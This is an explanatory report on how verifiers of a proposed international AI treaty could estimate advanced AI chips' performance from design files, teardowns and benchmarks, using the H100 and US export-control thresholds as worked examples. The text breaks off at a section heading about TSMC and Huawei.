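# Inferring what advanced AI chips can do from their designs and from teardowns, to verify arms-control agreements

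## What the method is and which rule it would check

Some proposed international agreements on AI would forbid or supervise work on better AI chips, the processors built mainly for the matrix arithmetic used to train and run AI models. One proposed way to check compliance is to estimate the performance of new chips, either from the design files that a factory receives or from a teardown, in which analysts take apart a finished chip, image it and measure it. Steady improvement across the world's new chips would suggest that someone was still doing the forbidden work. No such agreement is in force, but the laboratory methods are established and commercial firms already use them.

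### The proposal

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) proposes the idea in a catalogue of 28 mechanisms governments could use to check that nobody is doing banned AI research. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, whose governance team has proposed an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Eight of the mechanisms are for finding or deterring covert projects, twelve apply to organisations that have declared themselves to inspectors, five apply to the use of declared chips, and three are for stopping the spread of dangerous models and methods. "Monitoring chip fabrication" is ranked fifth of the twelve for declared organisations, in an informal order of priority that weighs costs against benefits.

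Scher writes that only a handful of companies, such as TSMC, Intel, SMIC and Samsung, make cutting-edge chips, and that these companies see much of what their customers design. Analysts could infer various performance characteristics from the designs or from the chips themselves, so a verification body (the organisation or group of states that checks compliance) could monitor world production for advances "along the relevant axes". Scher does not name the axes, set a baseline for measuring advances, or estimate the error in the inference. The method matters only under an agreement that restricts research on AI chips, and Scher qualifies chip design with "potentially" when listing examples of research that a treaty might restrict.

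The practical details therefore have to come from other fields. Chip engineers can work out a circuit's speed from its structure and recognise a manufacturing process from a cross-section of the chip. US export-control officials have written rules that classify chips by their calculated performance.

Another entry in the catalogue would act earlier, at the design stage. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA supply chip-design software, and foundries, which manufacture chips to other firms' designs, supply the technical kit that a designer needs for their particular factory. Scher suggests that these companies could give access only to legitimate organisations doing permitted research. That would hinder a violation, whereas examining the chips could reveal one that had already reached the factory.

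Earlier writers also proposed putting inspectors in chip factories, mostly for other purposes. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) proposed inspections to establish how many chips a factory makes and what kind. Inspectors might also examine a sample, perhaps midway through production, to confirm that it contains the agreed control mechanisms. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists checks that a factory makes only authorised designs, or no more than a maximum number of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds cameras and employee interviews, again to catch unauthorised production. Checking a chip against an authorised design is easier than estimating its performance, because the inspector only has to decide whether the two match.

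The performance check is still a minor part of this literature. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight proposed AI agreements and verification schemes. It finds production tracking in six and factory inspections in three, but its tables have no category for measuring a new chip's performance.

### The rule

The method would check compliance with Article VIII of a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would cap the computation used to train an AI model and bring most of the world's AI chips into monitored facilities. It would also restrict research, because better algorithms or hardware could otherwise undo the caps.

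Article VIII lists four kinds of restricted research. Two concern training AI systems. The other two are "advancements in the fabrication of AI-relevant chips or chip components" and "design of more performant or more efficient AI chips". A parallel text, Article VIII in *If Anyone Builds It*, lists five kinds, with identical wording for the two on chips.

A division of the treaty's technical body would sort "restricted" research into a prohibited class and a controlled class, and controlled work could continue under monitoring. (Scher's later catalogue uses "restricted" for the prohibited class alone.) If the division prohibited chip design outright, a better chip would be evidence of a violation. If it only controlled chip design, the same chip might be legal, and the verification body would have to compare it with what its designers had declared.

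Scher and colleagues defend the design clause by arguing that a data centre with more efficient chips would draw less electricity for the same work, and so would be easier to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten write that satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts but might miss smaller ones. Ten megawatts can power roughly 10,000 H100s, Nvidia's most advanced AI chip in 2024. If a new chip did twice as much work per watt, the equivalent of 20,000 H100s would fit under the same limit.

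The fabrication clause has a different justification. Governments can hope to track AI chips because advanced chipmaking is complex and few firms can do it, and a new way of making the chips might bypass those firms. But the clause also covers better processes at factories already under inspection, which would not put any chips beyond tracking. The case for covering those has to rest on concealment again, since a finer process usually yields more computation per watt.

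To check the research ban, the draft's Article IX relies mainly on interviews with researchers, records of their employment, and auditors inside selected organisations. This approach is harder to apply to hardware research because the most relevant companies employ about a million people, by the authors' count, though the crucial researchers may number only a few thousand. In their commentary, the authors suggest that monitoring the manufacturers could be cheaper than monitoring individuals, and Scher's entry on fabrication is consistent with this.

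Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and diplomacy in 2026 has produced nothing close to such an agreement. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that a series of talks was to begin by November. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Presidents Trump and Xi later agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement recorded the agreement. Trump has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

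### From design to server

Engineers turn the requirements for an AI chip into an abstract model of the circuit's logic, then use design software to turn that model into a layout, a geometric file that describes the chip layer by layer. Designing a cutting-edge AI chip takes a year or longer, according to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, an introduction for policymakers. Engineers design the chip for one process node, a generation of manufacturing technology. Node names such as "7 nm" do not give the size of anything on the chip. For each node, the foundry provides a process design kit, which contains the information designers need to draw and validate a chip for that factory.

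Many designers of advanced chips are "fabless", meaning that they own no factory. *How a chip is designed* explains that they send their files to a foundry in a step called tape-out. From then on, a second company has a detailed description of the chip's physical layout, months before there is a chip to take apart.

The foundry next has the layout made into photomasks, which work like stencils for light. A mask's pattern differs from the one it prints, to compensate for the way light bends at such small scales. Machines coat a wafer, a disc of silicon usually 300 mm across, with a light-sensitive chemical, expose it through the mask, develop the pattern, and etch away the material left uncovered. They repeat this with different masks and materials, building the transistors first and then the metal wiring above them. The wafer goes through hundreds of steps as a whole.

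Two measurements describe how fine a chip's features are. Metal pitch is the distance from the centre of one wire to the centre of the next on the same layer. Transistor density is the number of transistors per square millimetre. Engineers usually compute it from standard circuit cells because counting billions of transistors is impractical.

The finished wafer typically goes to another plant, where machines cut it into dies, each a single piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits. Some dies have defects, and the share that work well enough to sell is called the yield. The good dies go into packages. An AI chip's package normally also holds high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that set how fast the processor die can receive data. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* describes the usual arrangement, a TSMC technique called CoWoS, in which the die and the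 memory stacks lie side by side on a thin piece of silicon called the interposer. Manufacturers mount the packages on boards to make accelerators, build the accelerators into servers, and fit the servers into data-centre racks.

Even a simple count of parts can mislead. The H100 package contains six memory stacks, but IAPS notes that two versions of the chip ship with only five enabled. Counting the stacks in a photograph would overstate the working memory of those versions by a fifth.

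### Capability, process and number

Evidence about chips could help establish how capable a chip is, how advanced its manufacturing process is, and how many such chips exist. These three things can vary independently.

The clause on chip design concerns capability. The US export-control measure of capability is total processing performance (TPP), the peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Dividing TPP by the relevant die area gives performance density. The draft agreement also uses TPP. It sets one "H100-equivalent" at 15,824 TPP and requires monitoring for any connected set of AI chips with more than 16 times that capacity. A verification body would therefore need a performance rating for every new AI chip even without Article VIII.

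Such ratings would have to be accurate enough to detect a modest yearly change. IAPS cites a study in which the computational performance of AI chips doubles every 28 months, or grows by about 35 per cent a year. If estimates were off by that much, a full year of forbidden progress could go unnoticed.

The manufacturing process is a separate matter, covered by the fabrication clause. A country might develop a finer process and use it only for phone chips, in which case its AI chips would show no change. A designer might also get a faster AI chip out of an old process by using a better circuit or a bigger die. The draft also defines an "advanced computer chip" by its process, as one made at the 28-nanometre node or a more advanced one, and the parties could not sell such chips to outsiders without authorisation.

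Examining one chip does not show how many others exist. Under Article VI of the draft treaty, inspectors would track each new AI chip from fabrication until its installation in a declared facility. Production would stop at any factory where tracking was not feasible, and the treaty's governing council could cap annual output. Where direct counting fails, the number of chips has to be estimated from factory output. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* converts numbers of chips into numbers of wafers using die sizes, dies per wafer and yields, and a verification body could reverse the calculation to estimate chips from wafers. The number of chips matters at least as much as their quality. In an Epoch AI estimate that IAPS reports, larger quantities of chips account for about 40 per cent of the growth in training computation and better chips for about 27 per cent, with longer training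 runs making up the rest.

Article VI would place inspectors where they could check chip performance, but it doesn't give them a method for doing so. Scher and colleagues compare it with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which inspectors could weigh vehicles leaving a former missile plant and in some cases X-ray them. They concede that a chip's function and capabilities are harder to discern from the outside. They expect inspectors to recognise current AI chips by their large memory and specialised matrix-multiplying circuits, but that would only distinguish an AI chip from a phone chip. Ranking AI chips by performance requires their layouts or laboratory analysis. Inspectors would already be following every chip out of the factory, so they could presumably set some aside for teardown, but the draft leaves its monitoring methods to an unwritten annex.

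The draft covers how chips are used separately, in Article VII, through inspectors and cameras in data centres, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of declared workloads to check the declarations. All of these require access to working machines. An H100 that has spent a year training a prohibited model has the same circuits as one that has spent the year answering permitted queries, so a teardown of either would give the same performance estimate.

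## Calculating a chip's performance from its structure

The peak speed of an AI chip is the product of three numbers: how many arithmetic units it has, how many operations each unit completes per clock cycle, and how many cycles it runs per second. Fabrication fixes the number of units and their design, so an analyst can in principle recover both from a layout or a teardown. The maker sets the clock speed later and may also switch off some units. Both choices are hard to see in the silicon, which limits how precisely a verification body could rate a chip it had never seen running.

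### What a limit could measure

Koopmanschap and Barten note that an agreement can state its threshold in total operations, operations per second or TPP, and that it must also specify which types of chip it covers. A total number of operations describes a training run, so a limit on chip design has to use a property of the hardware instead. The table lists the main candidates, with values for the SXM version of Nvidia's H100, the model for large AI servers.

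| Quantity | Formula | Source of the inputs | H100 SXM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak rate | Arithmetic units × operations per unit per cycle × clock frequency | Die (units and their design); clock setting | 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits |
| TPP | Peak rate in trillions × bit length | As above, plus the number formats the units accept | About 15,830 |
| Performance density | TPP ÷ die area in mm² | As above, plus the die's dimensions | 19.4 |
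| Memory capacity | Memory stacks × capacity of each | Stacks in the package and memory dies in each stack | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | Data wires × transfers per second on each ÷ 8 | Wiring between memory and die; memory clock setting | 3,350 GB per second |
| Chip-to-chip bandwidth | Links × lanes per link × bits per second per lane ÷ 8 | Link circuits on the die; data-rate setting | 900 GB per second, both directions together |
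| Operations per joule | Peak rate ÷ power in watts | As for peak rate, plus the power limit | 1.4 trillion at 16 bits |

A chip's peak rate means little unless the precision, the number of bits the chip uses for each number, is also given. Lockwood, whose website catalogues supercomputer hardware, lists the H100's matrix units at 66.9 trillion operations per second on 64-bit numbers, 989.4 trillion on 16-bit numbers and 1,978.9 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Precision can also change which of two chips ranks higher. Nvidia's newer GB200 has about two and a half times the peak rate of the H100 at 16 bits. *Instruction-Aware Transfer of GPU Implementation Crossovers* (2026), a study of how scientific code performs on several Nvidia chips, puts the H100 ahead by a factor of 1.67 at 64 bits. A limit based on 64-bit arithmetic would therefore have rated the newer chip as less capable than the H100.

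TPP puts different precisions on one scale. Halving the bit length usually doubles the speed, so the H100 has the same TPP at 16 bits as at 8. Its TPP at 64 bits is only about 4,280, but the US rules count the highest value. TPP can miss progress, because a chip could gain a fast 4-bit mode and run suitable models much faster without its TPP rising. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire acknowledges that his TPP comparisons leave out the benefits of 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic.

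Limiting performance density closes a loophole in limits on TPP. A designer could get under a TPP limit by splitting a large chip into two, each with half the TPP, and selling them in pairs. Each would also have half the die area, so the density would stay the same. Density also reflects the manufacturing process more closely than TPP does, because a finer process fits more arithmetic circuits into each square millimetre.

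Memory bandwidth is simple to check. The A100, the H100's predecessor, has 5,120 data wires and a memory clock of 1,215 MHz with two transfers per cycle, according to Nvidia's white paper. Multiplying these three numbers and dividing by eight to convert bits to bytes gives 1,555 GB per second, the published figure. McGuire writes that memory bandwidth often matters more than TPP for running a model rather than training one. Bandwidth can also increase without a change to the processor. Lockwood describes the H200 as an H100 with more and faster memory, so a limit on TPP alone would treat the two chips the same.

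Chip-to-chip bandwidth matters because large models run on many chips at once. Nvidia's product page lists 900 GB per second for the SXM version of the H100 and 600 GB per second for the NVL version, so this figure too can vary between products of one design.

Operations per joule is the quantity most relevant to the draft treaty's provisions on concealment, and it also depends the most on settings. The SXM version delivers about 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule at its 700-watt limit, which Nvidia describes as configurable. The PCIe version, a card for ordinary servers, uses the same die design and delivers about 2.2 trillion at 350 watts. The A100 delivers about 0.8 trillion.

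### The H100 worked through

Nvidia groups the H100's arithmetic units into processor blocks, which it calls streaming multiprocessors. The SXM version has 132 active blocks, each with four matrix units (Tensor Cores), according to Nvidia's technical introduction to the chip (2022). *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Nvidia engineers on measuring how hard chips are working, gives 4,096 16-bit operations per cycle for each block, or 1,024 per matrix unit. By convention, a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, so each matrix unit completes 512 such pairs per cycle. The matrix units' top clock speed at this precision is 1.83 GHz.

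132 blocks × 4 matrix units × 1,024 operations × 1.83 billion cycles per second = 989.4 trillion operations per second

989.4 × 16 bits = TPP of about 15,830

15,830 ÷ 814 mm² = performance density of about 19.4

The peak rate matches the 989 trillion operations per second that Nvidia publishes. The draft treaty's H100-equivalent of 15,824 comes from multiplying the same figure, in trillions, by 16.

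The calculation depends on using the right figures from Nvidia's documents. The product page lists 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, twice the result above. That figure assumes sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips half the multiplications because two of every four values are zero. According to a footnote in Nvidia's datasheet, speeds without sparsity are half as high, and the US definition of TPP uses this lower, "dense" figure. Using the wrong clock speed would also cause an error. The processor blocks as a whole can run at 1.98 GHz, but applying that speed to the matrix units would give 1,070 trillion operations per second, about 8 per cent too high.

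The formula also reproduces the published value for the GB200. Pedersen and colleagues multiply 148 blocks by 8,192 operations per block per cycle and by 2.062 GHz to get 2,500 trillion operations per second. They use the general clock speed because Nvidia has not published a separate one for that chip's matrix units.

### What the silicon leaves open

An analyst who had only the die would start from more blocks than the product uses. The full H100 die has 144, but the SXM version uses 132 and the PCIe version 114, mainly because of yield. Spheron, a cloud-computing vendor, writes that Nvidia can still sell a die that cannot run 132 blocks reliably as a PCIe card with 114. The products also use only ten of the die's twelve memory controllers. Photographs of the bare die can show how many blocks it has, but a disabled block looks much like a working one.

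The manufacturer chooses the clock speed for each product, and Nvidia had not settled the H100's when it announced the chip. *NVIDIA Hopper GPU Architecture and H100 Accelerator Announced*, a news article from the launch, listed the clock as about 1.78 GHz and "Not Finalized". Nvidia later raised the SXM version's 64-bit matrix rating from 60 to 67 trillion operations per second and cut the PCIe version's 16-bit rating from 800 to 756 trillion, without changing the number of active blocks in either version.

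Suppose an analyst knows how the matrix units work but not whether 132 or 144 blocks are active, and knows only that the clock runs at between 1.4 and 2.0 GHz. The lowest combination gives 757 trillion operations per second, 23 per cent below the true figure, and the highest gives 1,180 trillion, 19 per cent above it. The TPP could be anything from 12,100 to 18,900. If chip performance doubles every 28 months, the rate that IAPS cites, the top of this range is about a year and a half of progress ahead of the bottom. If as few as 114 blocks might be active, the lowest estimate would fall to 654 trillion operations per second.

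Even that range depends on knowing how much each matrix unit does per cycle, which is harder to establish than the number of units. The A100 also has four matrix units in each block, but each completes 512 16-bit operations per cycle, half as many as a unit on the H100. An analyst who counted the H100's units and assumed they worked like the A100's would get half the true rate. To avoid this mistake, the analyst would have to trace the circuits inside a unit or find another source for its operations per cycle.

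The clock limits are also only judgements about what is plausible. The A100 runs at up to 1.41 GHz and the GB200 at up to 2.06 GHz, but Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card of the H100's generation, is rated at 2.52 GHz. Server chips run more slowly partly because so many units working at once draw a lot of power, and a maker with better cooling could run them faster.

### Running test programs

Most of this uncertainty goes away if the sample still works. The chip's software reports how many blocks are active and the maximum clock speed, and short test programs can check those reports and measure what each unit does.

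*Benchmarking and Dissecting the Nvidia Hopper GPU Architecture* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2024) timed a single matrix instruction, run 1,024 times, on an H800 PCIe, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. The instruction multiplies a 64 × 16 matrix by a 16 × 256 matrix, which takes 524,288 operations. A block needed 128 clock cycles for it, or 4,096 operations per cycle, which matches the figure Nvidia's engineers give. An instruction half the size took 64 cycles, which gives the same rate. A timing test can therefore supply the number of operations per cycle, the input that is hardest to read from the circuits.

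Luo and colleagues calculated the whole chip's speed from elapsed time, since the clock can change during a test. On matrices filled with zeros, the H800 ran at 729 to 732 trillion 16-bit operations per second, more than 95 per cent of its official peak of 756.5 trillion. With random numbers, the speed fell to about 665 trillion in one common mode, because the chip came close to its 350-watt power limit and slowed its clock. Fewer circuits switch on and off when the matrices contain only zeros, so the chip draws less power and can run closer to its peak.

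The choice of instructions made a larger difference. The H800 can run matrix instructions written for earlier Nvidia chips, but it averaged only 62.9 per cent of its peak with them. Inspectors testing an unfamiliar chip without the maker's programming tools could unknowingly use older instructions in the same way and underrate the chip by more than a third.

A chip can also test above its official figure. The RTX 4090 that Luo and colleagues tested exceeded its published peak by about 8 per cent because it ran at a higher clock speed than Nvidia had announced. Pedersen and colleagues, however, found that an H100 working continuously on large matrices averaged 1.35 GHz, well below its 1.83 GHz maximum. At that clock speed the formula gives only 731 trillion operations per second, which is below the range calculated from the silicon. Testers would therefore have to record the clock speed as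 well as the chip's performance, and adjust the result to the maximum clock speed.

Testing a chip and calculating its performance from its structure complement each other when the maker may be cheating. Control software could limit a sample's performance during an inspection, so a test shows only the minimum that the chip can do. Counting every unit on the die and assuming a high clock speed gives an estimate of the maximum. If the two figures are far apart, inspectors can ask the maker to explain the difference.

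### Peak rate and useful speed

A chip reaches its peak rate only while every matrix unit is busy in every cycle. In practice, the units often wait for data from memory or other chips, or for software to send them work. Pedersen and colleagues examined 608 training jobs that one research group ran on H100s in August and September 2025, with 8 to 5,888 chips per job. On average, the jobs used about 25 per cent of the peak rate, below the 35 to 50 per cent that Pedersen and colleagues consider healthy, so better-run clusters may do more computation with the same chips.

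Software alone can change a chip's useful speed by more than a generation of manufacturing does. Pedersen and colleagues describe another case, in which a team training a robotics model on 256 H100s had left a debugging option on. Turning it off raised the chips' utilisation 2.5 times. Other kinds of work come much closer to the peak speed. Lockwood reports that H100 and H200 supercomputers achieve 55 to 59 trillion operations per second per chip on the standard 64-bit benchmark, out of a possible 66.9 trillion.

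The gap also differs between makers. McGuire reports that researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs 60 per cent as well as Nvidia's comparable chip, although it has 80 per cent of the TPP. (He names the Nvidia chip as the H100 in one place and the H200 in another, but both have the same TPP.) On those figures, a TPP rating would overstate the Huawei chip's performance relative to Nvidia's by a third.

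*Instruction-Aware Transfer of GPU Implementation Crossovers* predicted how several programs for the same scientific calculation would compare on an H100 from their results on a GB200, using the ratios of the two chips' peak rates and memory bandwidths. For one pair of programs, the predicted ratio was 1.81 and the measured ratio was 0.89, so the prediction put them in the wrong order. Neither program was limited by arithmetic on the H100, so the difference in peak arithmetic rates was irrelevant.

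For checking a ban on chip design, peak rate still has a strong advantage over useful speed because it depends only on the hardware and its settings, so two laboratories should get the same answer. Useful speed can rise without a new chip. However, peak rate would not reflect some real hardware improvements, especially in memory, so a limit would need memory bandwidth as a separate measure.

### Where recent gains came from

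The draft treaty restricts both chip design and chip manufacturing, so it matters which has been producing the gains in performance. Nvidia (2022) divides the H100's roughly sixfold improvement over the A100 into four factors. The H100 has 22 per cent more active blocks and a clock about 1.3 times as fast. Its matrix units do twice as much per cycle at the same precision, and they can use 8-bit numbers, which doubles the rate again. On a logarithmic scale, the redesigned matrix units and the 8-bit format each account for about three-eighths of the gain, and the extra blocks and faster clock together account for the remaining quarter. The launch article similarly reports that the biggest improvements came where Nvidia had found ways for the chip to do less work.

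Nvidia credits the new manufacturing process with the extra blocks and the higher clock, which would make the process responsible for about a quarter of the gain. That share is probably too low, because the larger matrix units also needed many of the H100's transistors. The H100 has 80 billion, compared with 54.2 billion on the A100's slightly larger die. Some of the gain also came from using more electricity. Peak 16-bit speed rose by a factor of 3.2, but the power limit rose from 400 to 700 watts, so operations per joule rose only by a factor of 1.8.

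Manufacturing's share looks even smaller over a longer period. In a 2023 lecture at the Hot Chips conference, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, divided a thousandfold gain in chip performance over about ten years into factors of 16 from number formats, 12.5 from more complex instructions, 2 from sparsity and 2.5 from the manufacturing process. The same caution applies, because design improvements also use the extra transistors that a finer process provides. The comparison starts with 32-bit arithmetic and ends with 8-bit arithmetic, so part of the gain comes from using shorter numbers, which TPP is designed to discount.

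The GB200 gained mainly by using more silicon. Its 16-bit peak is 2.5 times the H100's, but Nvidia builds its processor from two large dies and the H100's from one, so the gain per die is about 26 per cent. The manufacturing process barely changed. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, describes the GB200's generation as using an enhanced version of the 4-nanometre process used for the H200, which has the same processor as the H100. The GB200 also has a 4-bit format with four times its 16-bit peak, though Pedersen and colleagues measured about 3.4 times the 16-bit speed in tests of large matrix multiplications.

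These figures suggest that monitoring the manufacturing process alone would miss much of the progress that Article VIII is meant to stop. Monitoring TPP alone would miss a different part, the doubling of the peak rate that came from 8-bit arithmetic. TPP rose by a factor of 3.2 between the A100 and the H100, from 4,992 to about 15,830, but that increase does not include the doubling. To detect it, inspectors would have to record the peak rate at each precision.

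### Limits based on these measures

Governments restricted computers by calculated speed long before AI chips existed. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through a committee called CoCom, which in the 1980s graded computers by "processing data rate", in bits per second. In the early 1990s they replaced this with composite theoretical performance, in millions of theoretical operations per second, which exporters calculated from a machine's specifications without running it. The formula multiplied each processor's speed by a weight of 1/3 + bits/96, where "bits" is the length of the numbers it processed, so a 64-bit operation counted in full and a 16-bit operation counted as half. TPP weights short numbers less, counting a 16-bit operation as a quarter of a 64-bit one.

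As ordinary computers kept overtaking the limits, the United States raised them. In 1995 the Clinton administration set the licensing threshold for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia at 7,000 million operations per second, and by early 2002 the Bush administration had raised it to 190,000 million. In 2006 the United States adopted another measure, adjusted peak performance, which counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more. This measure suited the supercomputers of the time but not AI chips, whose makers soon put most of their effort into arithmetic on shorter numbers.

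The US Commerce Department's October 2022 rule required a licence to export an AI chip to China if the chip reached both 4,800 on the measure now called TPP and 600 GB per second of bandwidth to other chips. The A100 met both conditions, with a TPP of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 GB per second. Nvidia then produced the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, with links of 400 GB per second. Nvidia did not slow the 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic used for AI, though it cut the H800's 64-bit speed sharply. The H800 PCIe that Luo and colleagues tested has 114 active blocks and a 16-bit peak of about 756 trillion operations per second, the same as the H100 PCIe. Its TPP was about 2.5 times the threshold, but its slower links made it legal to sell to China without a licence.

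In October 2023 the department dropped the condition on links and introduced performance density. The strictest controls covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A lower band covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, has a 16-bit peak of 148 trillion operations per second. Its TPP is therefore 2,368, just under the 2,400 limit, and its density on an 814 mm² die is 2.9, just under the 3.2 limit. Nvidia kept the links at 900 GB per second and gave the H20 faster memory than the H100's, since the rule restricted neither.

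The H20 also shows that rating a chip from its silicon can overstate its performance. McGuire calls it a degraded H200 and puts the H200's processing power at more than six times as high. An estimate from a full count of the die's units could therefore be too high by a factor of six or more, far outside the range for an H100 with ordinary settings. An agreement would have to specify whether its limit applies to the chip as sold, as the US thresholds do, or to what the die could do with all its units running. The second kind of limit would protect better against makers who might switch units back on, but it would also restrict weak products made from powerful designs.

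In April 2025 US officials told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell China the H20 or other chips that matched its memory bandwidth or chip-to-chip bandwidth. They later let sales resume. The rule of January 2026 went further. According to the Institute for Progress, it allows case-by-case licences for chips up to the performance of the H200 and AMD's MI325X, with ceilings of 21,000 for TPP and 6,500 GB per second for memory bandwidth, both a little above the MI325X. Officials set these limits to fit chips already on sale, whereas in 2022 and 2023 Nvidia had designed chips to fit the limits. The rule also caps a maker's exports at half the volume it ships to US customers, which the Institute for Progress estimates could mean up to a million chips.

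## What the design files show before a chip is made

A chip designer's files contain the figures that are hardest to recover from a finished chip, especially how many operations each arithmetic unit completes per clock cycle. The foundry receives a less readable version of the design. It can use this file to measure the chip's area, count its transistors and find its repeated blocks, but the file need not show what the chip is for or who will end up with it.

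### From code to masks

Engineers first write a chip's logic in a language such as Verilog, in code that sets out what every block does with its data in each clock cycle. A reader can see which number formats a matrix unit accepts and how many multiplications it can start at once, and check both by running the code in a simulator. Usually only the designer has the code for the whole chip. Designers often license blocks, such as memory controllers, from other companies, which keep the code for those blocks.

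Software then translates the code into a netlist, a list of the standard cells in the chip and the connections between them. A standard cell is a small ready-made circuit that performs one simple logical operation, and its documentation gives its area. Adding up the cells gives a transistor count and a rough area before anyone has decided where the cells will go. On-chip memory is easy to include, since the usual memory cell stores one bit in six transistors.

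Layout software then gives each cell a position and draws the wires, producing a set of polygons on numbered layers. The usual file formats store a repeated block once, with a list of its positions, so an analyst might count a chip's matrix units by counting the entries in that list. For a full H100 die, the count would be 576, four in each of 144 processor blocks. A designer could prevent this by storing every copy in full, but software could still find the repeated shapes.

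Memory interfaces are also easy to recognize, because they sit at the edges of the die and an industry standard fixes the pattern of their contacts. Each of the A100's five active memory stacks has 1,024 data wires, so counting the interfaces gives the total width of the memory connection but not its speed.

Software can estimate from a finished layout how long a signal takes to travel from one storage element to the next. The slowest path limits the clock speed. If it takes 0.55 billionths of a second, the chip can run at about 1.8 GHz, close to the top speed of the H100's matrix units. This method gives a much better estimate than guessing from similar products. But the delay changes with voltage, temperature and small variations in manufacturing, so engineers calculate it for several combinations of these conditions. They also exclude some slow paths that the chip never uses at full speed,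 and an outsider would need the designer's notes to know which ones.

The power that a chip uses for switching follows from a standard formula:

Power = activity × capacitance × voltage² × clock frequency

To estimate a chip's power use, an analyst can get the capacitance from the layout and the normal voltage from the documentation for the manufacturing process. The analyst also has to assume a workload, because activity, the share of the circuits that switch in a typical cycle, depends on the program and the data. Current that leaks through idle transistors adds to the total power.

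| Stage | Who usually has the file | What an analyst can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Logic code | Designer; suppliers of licensed blocks, for their own parts | Number formats, operations per cycle, planned number of units |
| Netlist | Designer; sometimes a design-services company | Transistor count, rough area, first estimate of clock speed |
| Layout | Designer, then foundry | Exact area, repeated blocks, memory interfaces, simulated clock and power |
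| Mask data | Foundry's mask shop or an outside mask maker | Area and the shapes on each layer |

At the mask shop, software adjusts the shapes for printing and cuts them into simpler pieces that a mask-writing machine can draw. This step may remove the list of repeated blocks. An advanced chip needs dozens of masks, so an outside company that made only a few of them could not reconstruct the circuit.

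### What the foundry can tell

A foundry could learn a good deal from a layout. Before tape-out, designers run a check in which software recognises transistors from overlapping shapes, rebuilds the circuit and compares it with the netlist. The foundry supplies the recognition rules, so it could rebuild the circuit itself. It would also recognise any standard cells from its own library. Working out that several thousand cells together form a 16-bit multiplier would be harder, because the layout need not include the names and comments that made the original code readable.

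US officials have doubts about this kind of review. In a 2025 rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that a chip's performance can be hard to assess from a design file, and that a foundry's contract with its customer could prohibit it from analysing the file at all. BIS preferred two cruder measures, the process node and the transistor count. A foundry always knows which node it is using, and it can determine the transistor count with the company that packages the chip.

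An arms-control agreement could remove part of this difficulty by overriding such contracts and requiring designers to submit their code and netlists. Inspectors could then get operations per cycle directly from the design, but designers would give up their most valuable secrets. Inspectors would still have to check that the code described the chip in the factory, which they could do by running the standard comparison between netlist and layout themselves.

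Even someone who fully understood the circuit could not tell from it what the chip would be used for. Matrix units are used for scientific computing and graphics as well as AI, and a layout does not identify the eventual buyer. The foundry may also deliver whole wafers for another company to cut and package. If that company puts two of the dies in one package, the product has twice the TPP of the die the foundry assessed.

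### Design software and process design kits

A foundry's process design kit specifies the minimum width and spacing of wires. It also includes models of how the transistors behave and the instructions that checking software uses to read each layer. Foundries issue kits under confidentiality agreements, usually long before tape-out, so each foundry knows which companies are preparing designs for its advanced nodes. A verification body with access to lists of these companies would have about a year's warning.

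Design software is harder to use as a checkpoint. Scher proposes that Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, which have most of the world market, serve only permitted research, but he does not explain how they would recognise a violation. Customers mostly run the programs on their own computers. Suppliers issue the licence keys, so they know which programs a customer can run, but they do not normally see the designs. Engineers also use the same programs to design phone processors and car chips. A supplier could easily refuse to deal with a banned company, but finding a forbidden project inside a legitimate company would require inspecting designs or recording what engineers do.

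The United States has already restricted the supply of chip-design software. In 2022 it imposed controls on software for designing the newest type of transistor, and according to BIS, a December 2024 rule clarified the controls on software keys. In May 2025 the United States told the three suppliers to stop selling to China without a licence, then withdrew the order in early July.

China's own chip-design tools are incomplete. Its largest supplier, Empyrean, is strongest in tools for analogue circuits and display panels and has covered less of the work needed for large digital chips. Huawei announced in March 2023 that it and Chinese partners had developed design tools for 14 nm and older processes. Although Huawei has been under a strict US export ban since 2020, it has kept producing designs for processes finer than 14 nm. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), in the SemiAnalysis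 report *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, write that SMIC makes 7-nm-class phone and AI processors for Huawei. Huawei might be using old or unlicensed copies of Western software, its own tools or some mixture.

Monitoring the three Western suppliers would therefore miss some of the most important designers. An agreement that included China could extend the same rules to Chinese toolmakers, but copies of the software that no supplier was tracking would still be a concern. Foundries are a better place to look because a layout has to reach one whatever software produced it, although the largest known failure of export controls on AI chips took place at a foundry.

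### How TSMC came to make dies for Huawei

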